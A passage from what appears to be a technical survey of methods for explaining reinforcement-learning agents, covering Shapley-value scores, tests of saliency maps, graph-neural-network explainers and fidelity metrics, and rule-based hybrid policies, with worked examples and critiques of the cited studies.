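We could divide up more than one of an agent's outputs this way. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out that earlier researchers had applied Shapley software to policies or value estimates without working out what the results meant. They argue that their own approach, SVERL, should also explain performance, the reward an agent actually obtains.

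Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that reads a direction and a distance from road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right, though the route to the left is equally short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn would take the car off the map and end the journey. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

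To calculate Shapley values, we need to know what the car would do if it couldn't see part of the sign. SVERL averages the car's behaviour over all the states the car actually visits that match the visible part. If the car sees neither feature, it could be at either junction, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction, so direction and distance always get equal scores.

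| What the score explains | Score of each feature, first junction | Score of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Performance: the points obtained | 0 | +2.5 |
| Value estimate: the points expected | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, seeing the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the two features share that increase. But the sign makes no difference to performance, because both routes are equally good. It lowers the value estimate from 8.5, the average of the two junctions, to 8, because it shows that the car still has far to go. The same feature in the same state can therefore correctly have a positive, zero or negative score, depending on whether the score measures its effect on the action, performance or the value estimate.

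At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and average 4 points. Seeing the sign is worth 5 points, or 2.5 for each feature. A city deciding which signs to maintain should use the performance scores, because the two signs look equally important in the behaviour scores.

To calculate performance, SVERL hides features only in the state it is explaining and leaves the agent's policy unchanged everywhere else. Value estimates don't reflect any change in behaviour, which can make them very misleading. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw. The value estimate is therefore zero in every state, so every square scores zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The performance scores highlight the opponent's two squares in that position.

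Performance scores can also be negative. In one small grid world, giving the agent only one of its two coordinates made it more likely to choose the wrong move.

Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's behaviour scores always average to zero over the states an agent visits. Each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and the departures cancel out. The average therefore can't show which features matter overall. Performance scores don't have to average to zero, but it isn't clear what their average means.

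### Estimating the scores for larger problems

Exact Shapley values require an output for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, and 36 have about 69 billion. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit at around 20 inputs. They also note that the 2023 experiments covered only small problems with exact solutions, not neural networks.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate the scores. One network takes a state with some features hidden and predicts the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same when features are hidden, so its best prediction is the average of the probabilities across those states, which is the value SVERL requires. A second network learns to divide the credit among the features and, once trained, produces the scores for any state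 in a single step.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the estimates had an average squared error below 0.01 compared with the exact values. Training was also stable on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody could calculate the exact scores to check the estimates. The second network learns from the first, so it can look well trained even if it is reproducing the first network's mistakes.

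One explanation from the larger game does look sensible. The agent's three most recent guesses were enough to work out the possible codes, and they received most of the credit. The empty rows and an earlier guess that added no information scored close to zero.

Rachum and colleagues suggest applying the same division of credit to a habit instead of a single decision. The output could be how often a driving agent fails to slow down behind another car, or how readily a chatbot gives in when a user objects. The scores would then show how much each input contributes to the habit. They haven't implemented this yet.

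### Testing what people read into the maps

Somebody has to interpret a saliency map before it explains an agent's behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. For some claims, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, it's hard to imagine an experiment that could prove them wrong.

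Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for such claims: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is true, the saliency should follow the thing when it moves. They tested this with a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. The game then draws the new screen, so the image is one it could produce.

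Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own, based on saliency maps of agents they had trained. The first came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce around behind it. The tunnel lit up on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they tested this by moving the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter on the right and dimmer on the left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

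The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent might be using it to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees but hardly changed the score's saliency. The correlation between their effects on reward and on saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

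Atrey and colleagues also found little support for the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, which had suggested that the agent was responding to danger. Over 1,000 frames, only two of the five enemies showed a clear correlation between distance and saliency, and those correlations were weak and had opposite signs. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlation nearly disappeared.

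So none of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues didn't retest the 46 published claims, so this result doesn't refute them. It's also unclear whether the maps were wrong or people misread them. If the Breakout network responds differently to tunnels on the left, an uneven map is accurate, and the mistake was to assume that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel.

The Amidar result partly supports the use of saliency maps. The map suggested that the agent depended on the displayed score, which few people would have guessed, and changing the score did harm its play. But the map was a poor guide to how strongly the agent depended on the score and what the agent used it for. This fits Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps should be used to form hypotheses, which are then tested by experiment.

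Shapley values need the same caution, because people can find a convincing explanation even when the values are wrong. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that one coordinate of a simulated taxi mattered much more than the other, and gave a convincing reason. In 2025 they corrected the result because they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

### What to put in place of a missing input

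Every score in this section depends on what replaces the original input. We set the robot's absent inputs to 0 and got Shapley values of 2/3 for x3 and 1/6 for each of the others. If we set them to 1, nothing changes and all three values are zero. If we choose 0 or 1 at random, the values are 5/24 for x3 and 1/12 for each of the others, which makes x3 two and a half times as important as x1 rather than four times.

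Every combination of the robot's inputs is possible, but Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring part of a video game's screen produces an image the game would never draw. A high score could mean that the agent relies on that region, or only that the blur disrupted its decision.

Replacing the input with a special value that means "unknown" doesn't solve the problem if that value never appeared in training, because the agent hasn't learned to treat it as missing information. Training a new agent without the input doesn't solve it either, because the new agent may follow a different policy.

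Shapley software often takes the missing values from other states, ignoring any connection between inputs. This can create impossible states, and Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to them can't be interpreted. SVERL therefore averages only over states that the agent visits.

The disadvantage of SVERL's choice is that an input can get credit even if the policy never uses it. Suppose the car at the junction uses only the direction on the sign. If we fill in missing values from other states, direction scores 0.5 and distance scores 0, which matches what the policy computes. SVERL gives them 0.25 each because, in the states the car visits, the distance is as informative as the direction. Formal explanations involve the same trade-off when they count only possible states.

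Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some extent, so unused inputs are rare. That doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a robot still depends on a faulty sensor. SVERL could give the faulty sensor a high score if it usually agrees with a working one, even if the faulty sensor has almost no effect on the network. The engineer would learn more by calculating the scores both ways. An input that scores highly under SVERL but close to zero with borrowed values probably carries useful information that the policy hardly uses.

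## Finding the part of a graph that a trained policy relies on

Altering one edge at a time can miss edges that matter only in combination. Several methods therefore search for a small sub-graph from which the trained neural network still produces nearly the same output. Researchers first used these methods on neural networks that classify molecules or social networks, and later on agents.

### GNNExplainer

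Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe the best-known of these methods, which has the same name as the paper. It looks for a sub-graph G_S and a set of node features X_S that share as much information as possible with the output Y:

MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one action and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. H(Y) doesn't depend on the sub-graph, so the best sub-graph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty. This criterion could favour a sub-graph that makes the network confident about a different action, so to explain a particular choice, the method maximises the probability of that choice instead.

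A graph with 40 edges has about a trillion sub-graphs, too many to try. GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge's strength by it, and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. In simplified form, it minimises:

loss = −log P(chosen action | masked graph) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The second term penalises large explanations. Another term pushes each edge's value towards 0 or 1, and the method finally discards edges with low values. A second mask does the same for features.

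Suppose the cooking agent chooses "dice potato" and λ is 0.05.

| Edges kept | Probability of dicing | −log P | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| (potato, needs, diced), (knife, in, player) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| (knife, in, player) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The method selects the two-edge explanation. With λ at 0.7, it would select the single edge, so the explanation's length depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. The sub-graph also lacks the guarantee that a sufficient set provides, because the method checks only that the policy chooses the same action when the other edges are missing.

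### A robot that stacks blocks

*Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies GNNExplainer to a policy that controls a robot arm. The graph has a node for each block and each goal, which is a position where a block should end up. Every node is connected to every other. Each node's five features are its type, its three coordinates and whether the goal is filled. At each step the policy selects a block and a goal, and a separate program moves the block there.

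The policy chooses among all the nodes, so Lin and colleagues kept every node in the explanation and searched only for the important edges and features, up to a maximum number of each. Their diagrams show the three most important edges and the most important feature. The explanation is that the policy chose a block because of its relationship with certain neighbours, and mainly because of its height.

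The important edges always started or ended at the selected block. Lin and colleagues concluded that the policy's decision depended on how that block related to its neighbours. But the network's design makes this pattern likely whatever the policy has learned. The network computes a block's score from the list of numbers at that block's node, and information from the rest of the graph can reach the node only through its edges. The result is therefore some evidence that the explainer works, but it reveals little about this particular policy.

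The main policy, which had learned by imitating 20 demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, relied on the features for height and for whether a goal was unfilled. Across 100 decisions in a five-block task, Lin and colleagues compared it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The second policy performed worse and relied almost entirely on height.

A similar pattern appeared among policies that had all learned by imitation. One type of network relied only on coordinates, and it filled 60% of the goals when it had to build three stacks. Two other types used the "unfilled" feature and filled more than 99%. This suggests that the first network had learned a rule that works only for a single stack. A direct test would be to change the "unfilled" feature and see which policies' actions change.

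### Edges that work together

In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show why the simple method of scoring every edge and building a sub-graph from the highest-scoring ones can fail. Their example is a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The real cause is often a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms. The bond between the nitrogen and a neighbouring carbon often appears alongside this group, and one scoring method ranked that bond first.

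| Bonds given to the network | Predicted probability of causing mutations |
|---|---|
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.72 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.95 |
| The nitrogen–carbon bond | 0.31 |
| The nitrogen–carbon bond and a carbon–carbon bond | 0.35 |

The second nitrogen–oxygen bond adds 0.23 to the probability, while the carbon–carbon bond adds only 0.04 to the bond before it. An edge's contribution therefore depends on which edges are already in the explanation. Wang and colleagues build the sub-graph one edge at a time and score each candidate e by what it adds to the edges chosen so far, G:

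score(e) = P(full graph) × log [ P(G and e) / P(G) ]

Here P is the probability of the original prediction. Trying every candidate at every step is slow, so they trained a reinforcement-learning agent to pick the edges. With only 10% of the edges, the agent's sub-graphs reproduced the network's predictions more often than sub-graphs from any earlier method they tested.

Adding edges one at a time can still miss edges that matter only in combination. Suppose the cooking agent dices only if (potato, needs, diced) and (knife, in, player) are both present. Adding either edge alone to an empty graph doesn't affect the agent's decision to dice, so a search that always adds the best next edge may not start with either.

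In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead remove edges from the full graph. They also measure each edge's average effect across a group of similar graphs, which they make by randomly adding and removing edges. In one molecule, a carbon–carbon bond had an apparent effect of 0.35, but its average effect across the group was 0.03. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.5, so they dropped the bond. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to the quirks of one graph, but it can miss an edge that the agent relied on in that graph if the edge rarely matters in similar ones.

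GNNExplainer adjusts all its mask values together, so it can in principle find edges that work as a pair. But it gives each edge its own value, and *Applying Graph Explanation to Operator Fusion* (2025), a study of how to run neural networks efficiently, notes that the edges it selects may not connect to one another. A reader would then have to work out how they fit together.

### When the smallest sub-graph is misleading

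A sub-graph can reproduce the output and still misrepresent how the network produced it. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) trained a network to predict whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another, which requires counting all the edges of both colours. But if a graph has five black edges and three blue ones, a single black edge produces the same output as the whole graph and is a much smaller explanation.

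Every edge GNNExplainer selected was relevant, but it found only 16.8% of the edges the network needed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because the search starts from the known answer and looks for the fewest edges that reproduce it.

GraphMask trains a small network to select which edges to keep. The network uses only the information available when a message passes along an edge, not the final answer, and it learns one rule from many examples. When it drops an edge, it replaces the message with a learned default value. GraphMask found all the edges needed for the counting task, and 98.8% of those it selected were relevant. The GraphMask paper introduces this task to expose hindsight bias, so the size of the method's advantage may not carry over to other problems.

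They did find signs of the same bias in a network that answers questions about documents. Removing the edges in its first layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer, yet GNNExplainer gave the first layer only 4.3% of its total score.

### Teams that have to communicate

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tests explainers on teams of three, four and five simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents can't sense one another, so they have to communicate. In the graph, each agent is a node and each communication channel is an edge.

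In the navigation task, each agent must reach its own goal without hitting the others, and it knows only its own position, speed and goal. In the passage task, the team starts in formation on one side of a wall and must get through a narrow gap and re-form on the other side. In the discovery task, the agents search for a landmark, and at least two must be there at the same time.

The policies use attention, a mechanism that gives each incoming message a weight. An agent's weights, including the one for its own information, add up to 1, and the agent sums the weighted messages before choosing its action. Kailas and colleagues compared three explainers. GraphMask either keeps a channel or drops it, while GNNExplainer gives each channel a value between 0 and 1. AttentionExplainer reports the attention weights without doing any search.

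### Fidelity and unfaithfulness

To score an explanation, Kailas and colleagues ran the policy F on the full graph G, on the explanation G_S alone, and on what remains when the explanation is taken out:

positive fidelity = | F(G) − F(G without G_S) |

negative fidelity = | F(G) − F(G_S) |

delta fidelity = positive fidelity − negative fidelity

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp( −KL( F(G) ‖ F(G_S) ) )

Positive fidelity is high if the policy depends on the explanation's channels, and negative fidelity is low if those channels are enough to reproduce the policy's output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in SARFA, so unfaithfulness is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the match gets worse.

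Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.8 and otherwise turns right. The table shows three possible explanations.

| | Explanation alone: P(left) | Remainder alone: P(left) | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Poor explanation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.28 |
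| Good explanation, but other channels carry the same information | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a limitation of delta fidelity. The explanation reproduces the decision exactly, but its delta fidelity is 0 because the agent would have made the same decision without that part of the graph. When several agents in a team pass on the same information, a low score may reflect this redundancy rather than a fault in the explainer.

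On ordinary policies, GNNExplainer tended to have the best delta fidelity. GraphMask tended to have the worst and to be the least faithful, probably because an all-or-nothing choice can't represent many small influences. AttentionExplainer was slightly more faithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly less faithful in the other four.

### Penalising spread-out attention

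Kailas and colleagues then changed how the policies learn. They added the entropy of the attention weights to the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = usual loss + λ × H(attention weights)

The entropy penalty encourages each agent to concentrate its weights on a few channels. In a team of three, equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39.

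AttentionExplainer gained the most. Its positive and negative fidelity both improved consistently, and it overtook GNNExplainer on delta fidelity and faithfulness. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask became more faithful, but its delta fidelity hardly changed because its positive fidelity got worse.

They offer a mathematical reason for the improvement. If the explanation gives a channel a weight of 0.3, the remainder gives it 0.7. They argue that lower entropy increases the total difference between the two. This is only partly true, because each agent's total difference stays the same until one weight exceeds one half. In a team of five, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have lower entropy than equal weights, but the total difference is 3 in both cases.

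Training with the penalty also produces a different policy, so it may help a team that is about to train its agents, but it can't improve the explanation of an already trained policy.

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of performance. The averages below, without and with the penalty, are less uniform than that.

| Task | Agents | Reward | Success rate | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
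| Navigation | 3 | 2.32 → 2.29 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 48 → 49 |
| Navigation | 4 | 3.05 → 3.03 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 61 → 64 |
| Navigation | 5 | 4.75 → 4.64 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 201 → 176 |
| Passage | 3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45 → 49 |
| Passage | 4 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 120 → 120 |
| Passage | 5 | 37.9 → 33.2 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 85 → 100 |
| Discovery | 3 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 112 → 145 |
| Discovery | 4 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 95 → 135 |
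| Discovery | 5 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 113 → 109 |

The navigation results support their conclusion. In the passage task with four agents, more agents reached their goals, but the reward fell by more than a quarter and the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 58% to 32%. Teams of three and four also took longer to find the landmark, though some of this delay may be chance, because discovery times varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 100 steps.

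When the navigation policies ran with larger teams than in training, AttentionExplainer's advantage shrank, and each of the two methods was best in some cases.

### What it means to remove an edge

All these scores depend on removing edges, which can mean either deleting them from the graph or silencing the messages they carry. Suppose a node averages three messages, so each has a weight of 1/3. If we delete two of the edges, the network recalculates the average and the remaining message gets a weight of 1. If we only silence two of the messages, the remaining one keeps its weight of 1/3. Attention has the same ambiguity because its weights must add up to 1.

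Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, tested how much this matters. They ranked edges using each kind of removal, then scored each ranking using both kinds. How the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal used for scoring in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal that had produced it. These networks classified graphs rather than controlling agents, but some used the same type of attention layer as the teams above. A fidelity score for such a policy is hard to interpret unless we know which kind of removal was used to calculate it.

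*GInX-Eval* (2023) warns that either kind can also create graphs unlike any in the training data, just as blurring part of a video game's screen creates unfamiliar images. The problem is acute for the communicating teams because every agent had a channel to every other at every step of the experiments. Every fidelity score therefore measures a response to an unfamiliar pattern of communication.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes removing a random portion of the edges instead of all of them and averaging over many samples. This keeps the altered graphs closer to the original. It probably helps, but the scores will depend on how many edges one chooses to remove.

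### Attention and influence

An attention weight shows how much of a message gets through, not what the message contributes. If one agent always sends the same message, its neighbour could give it a weight of 0.9 and still learn nothing from it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a related problem in a language network that multiplies each message by a number between 0 and 1. Removing the messages with unusually low numbers, 42% of the total, reduced performance by 16.1%. The low numbers had been scaling those messages, not marking them as unimportant.

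Papers on electricity networks differ in how much they infer from attention weights. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) examines how attention between regions changes with the seasons but does not treat the weights as proof of causal influence. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) trains a policy to reconfigure a power grid and describes its attention layers as prioritising critical connections, such as heavily loaded lines. This reasonably describes the layers' purpose, but only an experiment could show that the policy depends on those lines. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of power-systems research, describes the measures for evaluating graph explanations as largely underdeveloped. It also notes that few researchers have looked for the smallest change to a graph that would change a prediction.

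### Explaining the controls of a chemical reactor

*Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (Lee and Mitrai, 2026) applies GNNExplainer to a network that sets the flow into a chemical reactor. The network learned from a conventional solver's solutions, not by reinforcement learning. Its graph links each variable, such as the flow at a given minute, to the constraints it appears in. GNNExplainer took about two seconds to explain each control action, and in the example examined, the sub-graphs it selected reproduced the network's flow rates to within 0.34 litres a minute on average.

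For the first action, the five most important edges included one to the limit on how fast the flow may rise and one to the limit on how fast it may fall. Only the limit on falling constrained the solution, but the limit on rising scored slightly higher. The second most important edge concerned the reactor's state more than nine minutes later. An engineer might find this puzzling, and the fidelity error can't show whether the network works this way or the explainer chose badly. In either case, the sub-graph explains the network's prediction, not why the solver's answer is optimal.

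### The expected benefit to non-experts

Kailas and colleagues expect sub-graph explanations to help non-experts understand how a team coordinates. They cite an earlier user study of multi-robot navigation in which people wanted to know which robots influenced which. But their evaluation compares only network outputs and doesn't test whether people can use the sub-graphs to understand or predict what a team will do.

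The amount of information AttentionExplainer produces could be an obstacle. A team of five has 25 attention weights at each step, including each agent's weight for its own information, and a navigation run without the penalty lasted about 200 steps. AttentionExplainer would produce about 5,000 numbers for that run. Kailas and colleagues suggest that future work could summarise the sub-graphs in ordinary language.

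## Policies built to act on a few named inputs

A search for sub-graphs explains a network after training, so the explanation may not match what the network computes. The alternative is to build a policy that can act only on a few named inputs, so the list of inputs is the explanation. Mu and colleagues did this for half of each decision in the cooking games. Their hybrid policy uses a graph neural network to choose a type of action, such as "cut", then counts edges to choose the action itself.

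### Building the two-step policy

Mu and colleagues started with a teacher, an ordinary network that had learned by Q-learning to play the training games almost perfectly. They recorded 300,000 states from its games, along with the action it chose in each. The teacher made some random moves, which added states that a perfect player would rarely reach. The teacher has to be competent. When they used one that played at random, the final policy scored only 15 out of 100 on new games.

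The researchers then grouped the actions into types by meaning. For example, "slice potato with knife" and "dice cheese with knife" are both "cut" actions and share the template "verb object with knife". These types are specific to the cooking games, so a different task would need new ones. A graph neural network learned to predict the type of the teacher's action from the whole graph, which is easier than predicting the exact action because there are only a few types.

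The rules for the second step come from the same recorded states. If the teacher's action was "dice apple", the program replaces "apple" with "object" throughout the state, so that (apple, in, player) becomes (object, in, player). What it learns about apples then also applies to potatoes. For each action type k, it gives every edge e an importance score:

importance of e for type k = freqₖ(e) × log( 1 / freq(e) )

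Here freqₖ(e) is the share of type-k states that contain the edge, and freq(e) is the share of all states that do. The formula is adapted from one that ranks words in documents, where a word is informative if it's common in one document and rare elsewhere. In a game whose only room is the kitchen, (player, at, kitchen) is true in every state, so it scores log(1) = 0 for every type. An edge that appears in 95% of cutting states but only 20% of all states scores 0.95 × 1.61 = 1.53, using natural logarithms.

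Edges that score above a fixed threshold form the supporting edge set for that type. The program found four such edges for "cut" at the lowest difficulty level.

| Edge | Importance | Filled in for "dice potato" |
|---|---|---|
| (object, in, player) | 1.70 | (potato, in, player) |
| (object, needs, the cut named by the verb) | 1.67 | (potato, needs, diced) |
| (object, part of, cookbook) | 1.01 | (potato, part of, cookbook) |
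| (object, is, uncut) | 0.98 | (potato, is, uncut) |

For each available action of the chosen type, the policy fills in these edges and counts how many are in the current graph. It then picks the action with the most matches.

### Dicing or slicing

Suppose the network has chosen "cut". The player is holding an uncut potato, which must be diced for the recipe, and an uncut carrot, which isn't in the recipe.

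| Supporting edge | Dice potato | Slice potato | Dice carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is holding it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The recipe wants this cut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is in the recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is uncut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The policy dices the potato. Only (potato, needs, diced) distinguishes dicing from slicing, so it is the decisive input for someone who asks why the agent didn't slice. The edge with the highest importance score, (potato, in, player), makes no difference here because the player is holding both vegetables. The importance scores only determine which edges enter the set, and each edge in the set then counts for one point.

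Even once the network has chosen "cut", the four edges aren't quite enough to determine the action. If the recipe also required the carrot to be sliced, "slice carrot" would score 4 too, and the rule couldn't break the tie, though either action would be correct. The choice of the potato therefore also depends on the absence of other edges from the graph, which a list of supporting edges doesn't show.

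The list doesn't mention the knife, but adding (knife, in, player) wouldn't change the second step, because every cutting action would gain a point. The knife matters for whether to cut at all, which the network determines.

### Scores on new games

Mu and colleagues compared their policy with its teacher and with a version of Adhikari and colleagues' agent that receives the true graph. The table gives scores out of 100 on 20 unseen games at each level.

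| Level | Rooms | Ingredients | Processing | Adhikari and colleagues' agent | Teacher | Two-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Cutting | 83.8 | 83.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Cutting and cooking | 53 | 68 | 100 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | None | 33.3 | 50 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Cutting and cooking | 23.6 | 30.9 | 49.7 |

The improvement is large at every level except the third. A level 3 game has three sub-tasks, so the gap of 1.7 points is about one sub-task out of 60. These games mostly require finding a way through nine rooms. The rules probably help less there because they check edges one at a time, while planning a route requires linking several.

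The two-step policy did better than its teacher on new games, but on the level 4 training games it scored 65.5 to the teacher's 100. It therefore sacrificed some performance for interpretability, although Mu and colleagues contrast their method with others that do this.

They also replaced the counting rule with a second network. At level 1, both versions scored 100 on the training games, but on new games the two-network version scored 70 and the version with rules scored 100. Since 70 is below the teacher's 83.8, splitting the decision into two steps doesn't seem to help by itself. The benefit comes from the rules, and perhaps largely from the templates, which build in the assumption that potatoes and carrots work the same way.

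### Extra edges and missing edges

Another experiment added random edges to the graph and deleted some of the real ones. At level 4, the results were as follows.

| Edges added | Edges deleted | Teacher | Two-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 65.5 |
| 20% | None | 38 | 64 |
| 60% | None | 8 | 59 |
| 20% | 6% | 44 | 41 |
| 60% | 6% | 10 | 46 |

Extra edges hardly affect the two-step policy, because a random edge rarely matches a supporting one. Missing edges do more damage. For example, if (potato, needs, diced) disappears, dicing and slicing tie at 3 points each. At level 1, the teacher scored 100 under every combination of noise, while the two-step policy scored as low as 91.

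Mu and colleagues ran this experiment on the training games because neither agent did well enough on the new games for a useful comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the policy handles noise in new games.

### The unexplained first step

The supporting edges explain why the agent diced the potato instead of slicing it, but not why it cut the potato instead of cooking it or opening the fridge. A network as opaque as the teacher makes that choice. If only one cutting action is available, the network has in effect made the whole decision, and the edges explain none of it. Mu and colleagues say they didn't expect the network to be interpretable. One could search the network for an influential sub-graph, but that brings back the doubts about faithfulness that the rules were meant to remove.

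A more recent design gives the rules a larger role. In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, a set of rules chooses the actions and a neural network estimates how good those actions are. The agent has no opaque first step, although the network still influences which rules it learns.

The supporting edges also come from counting which edges appear alongside an action, without testing whether they matter to it. An edge that merely tends to be present when the teacher cuts something can pass the threshold as easily as a real reason for cutting. Mu and colleagues checked the four "cut" edges and judged them all to be prerequisites. But two of them overlap, since an ingredient that the recipe wants diced must be in the recipe.

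How often an agent uses a concept can be a poor guide to how much that concept matters to its performance. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts and uses that concept to choose its move. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever its most common concept was active (33.0% of positions), its win rate fell to 90.6%. Doing the same for a concept active in only 15.4% of positions reduced the win rate to 51.8%.

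Mu and colleagues' formula is better than a simple count because it discounts edges that are common everywhere, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing an edge. Deleting one supporting edge at a time and replaying the games would be easy, but the published experiments replace whole components instead.

If a coincidental edge got into the set, the explanation would still be faithful, because the policy would count that edge. The policy would be wrong, and a person reading the rules could notice the error.

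### A text-game agent tested on people

Mu and colleagues report no test of their rules on people, but Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, asked people about a similar agent, HEX-RL. It plays text adventures and has to build its own graph from the descriptions by answering questions such as "What am I carrying?" The graph has four parts: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other facts such as location. Attention weights pick out the most influential facts, and templates turn them into sentences such as "I have lamp".

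Forty people, most of whom didn't know the games, compared these graph-based sentences with explanations made from highlighted words in the game's text. They chose which explanation made them more confident in the agent's choice, which seemed more human-like and which better helped them understand the choice. Most preferred the graph-based sentences on all three questions. The answers were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so they may reflect one overall impression. The study didn't test whether people could predict the agent's behaviour.

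HEX-RL's explanations are less certain to be faithful than a count of edges, because a fact with a high attention weight may not have changed the action. Some of its explanations also failed because the agent had built its graph incorrectly. Mu and colleagues' agent avoids this problem only because the game engine supplies a perfect graph.

### Limiting what the agent can see

An agent that plays from pixels has no named edges to count, but its designers can limit how much of the screen reaches the part that chooses actions. This is called an attention bottleneck. In the version by Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, a vision network first turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location i has a key K(i), which describes what is there, and a value V(i), which holds the information to pass on.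 The agent's memory produces a query q, and the bottleneck computes:

weight of location i = exp( q · K(i) ) / Σ exp( q · K(j) )

answer = Σ weight of i × V(i)

The sums run over all locations. At each step, the agent sends four queries, and the four answers are its only information about the current screen. This restriction didn't harm its play. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 407% of the human level, compared with 284.5% for the better of two networks without the bottleneck.

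Mott and colleagues tested whether the bright areas on their attention maps were the ones the agent used. When they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, scores stayed broadly the same in the four games they tried. They also pasted a fish into the game Seaquest at a place and time where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired.

Even so, Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may be incomplete. One reason is that the vision network mixes information from nearby parts of the screen and from earlier frames before attention is applied, so a bright spot on the map may carry information from somewhere else.

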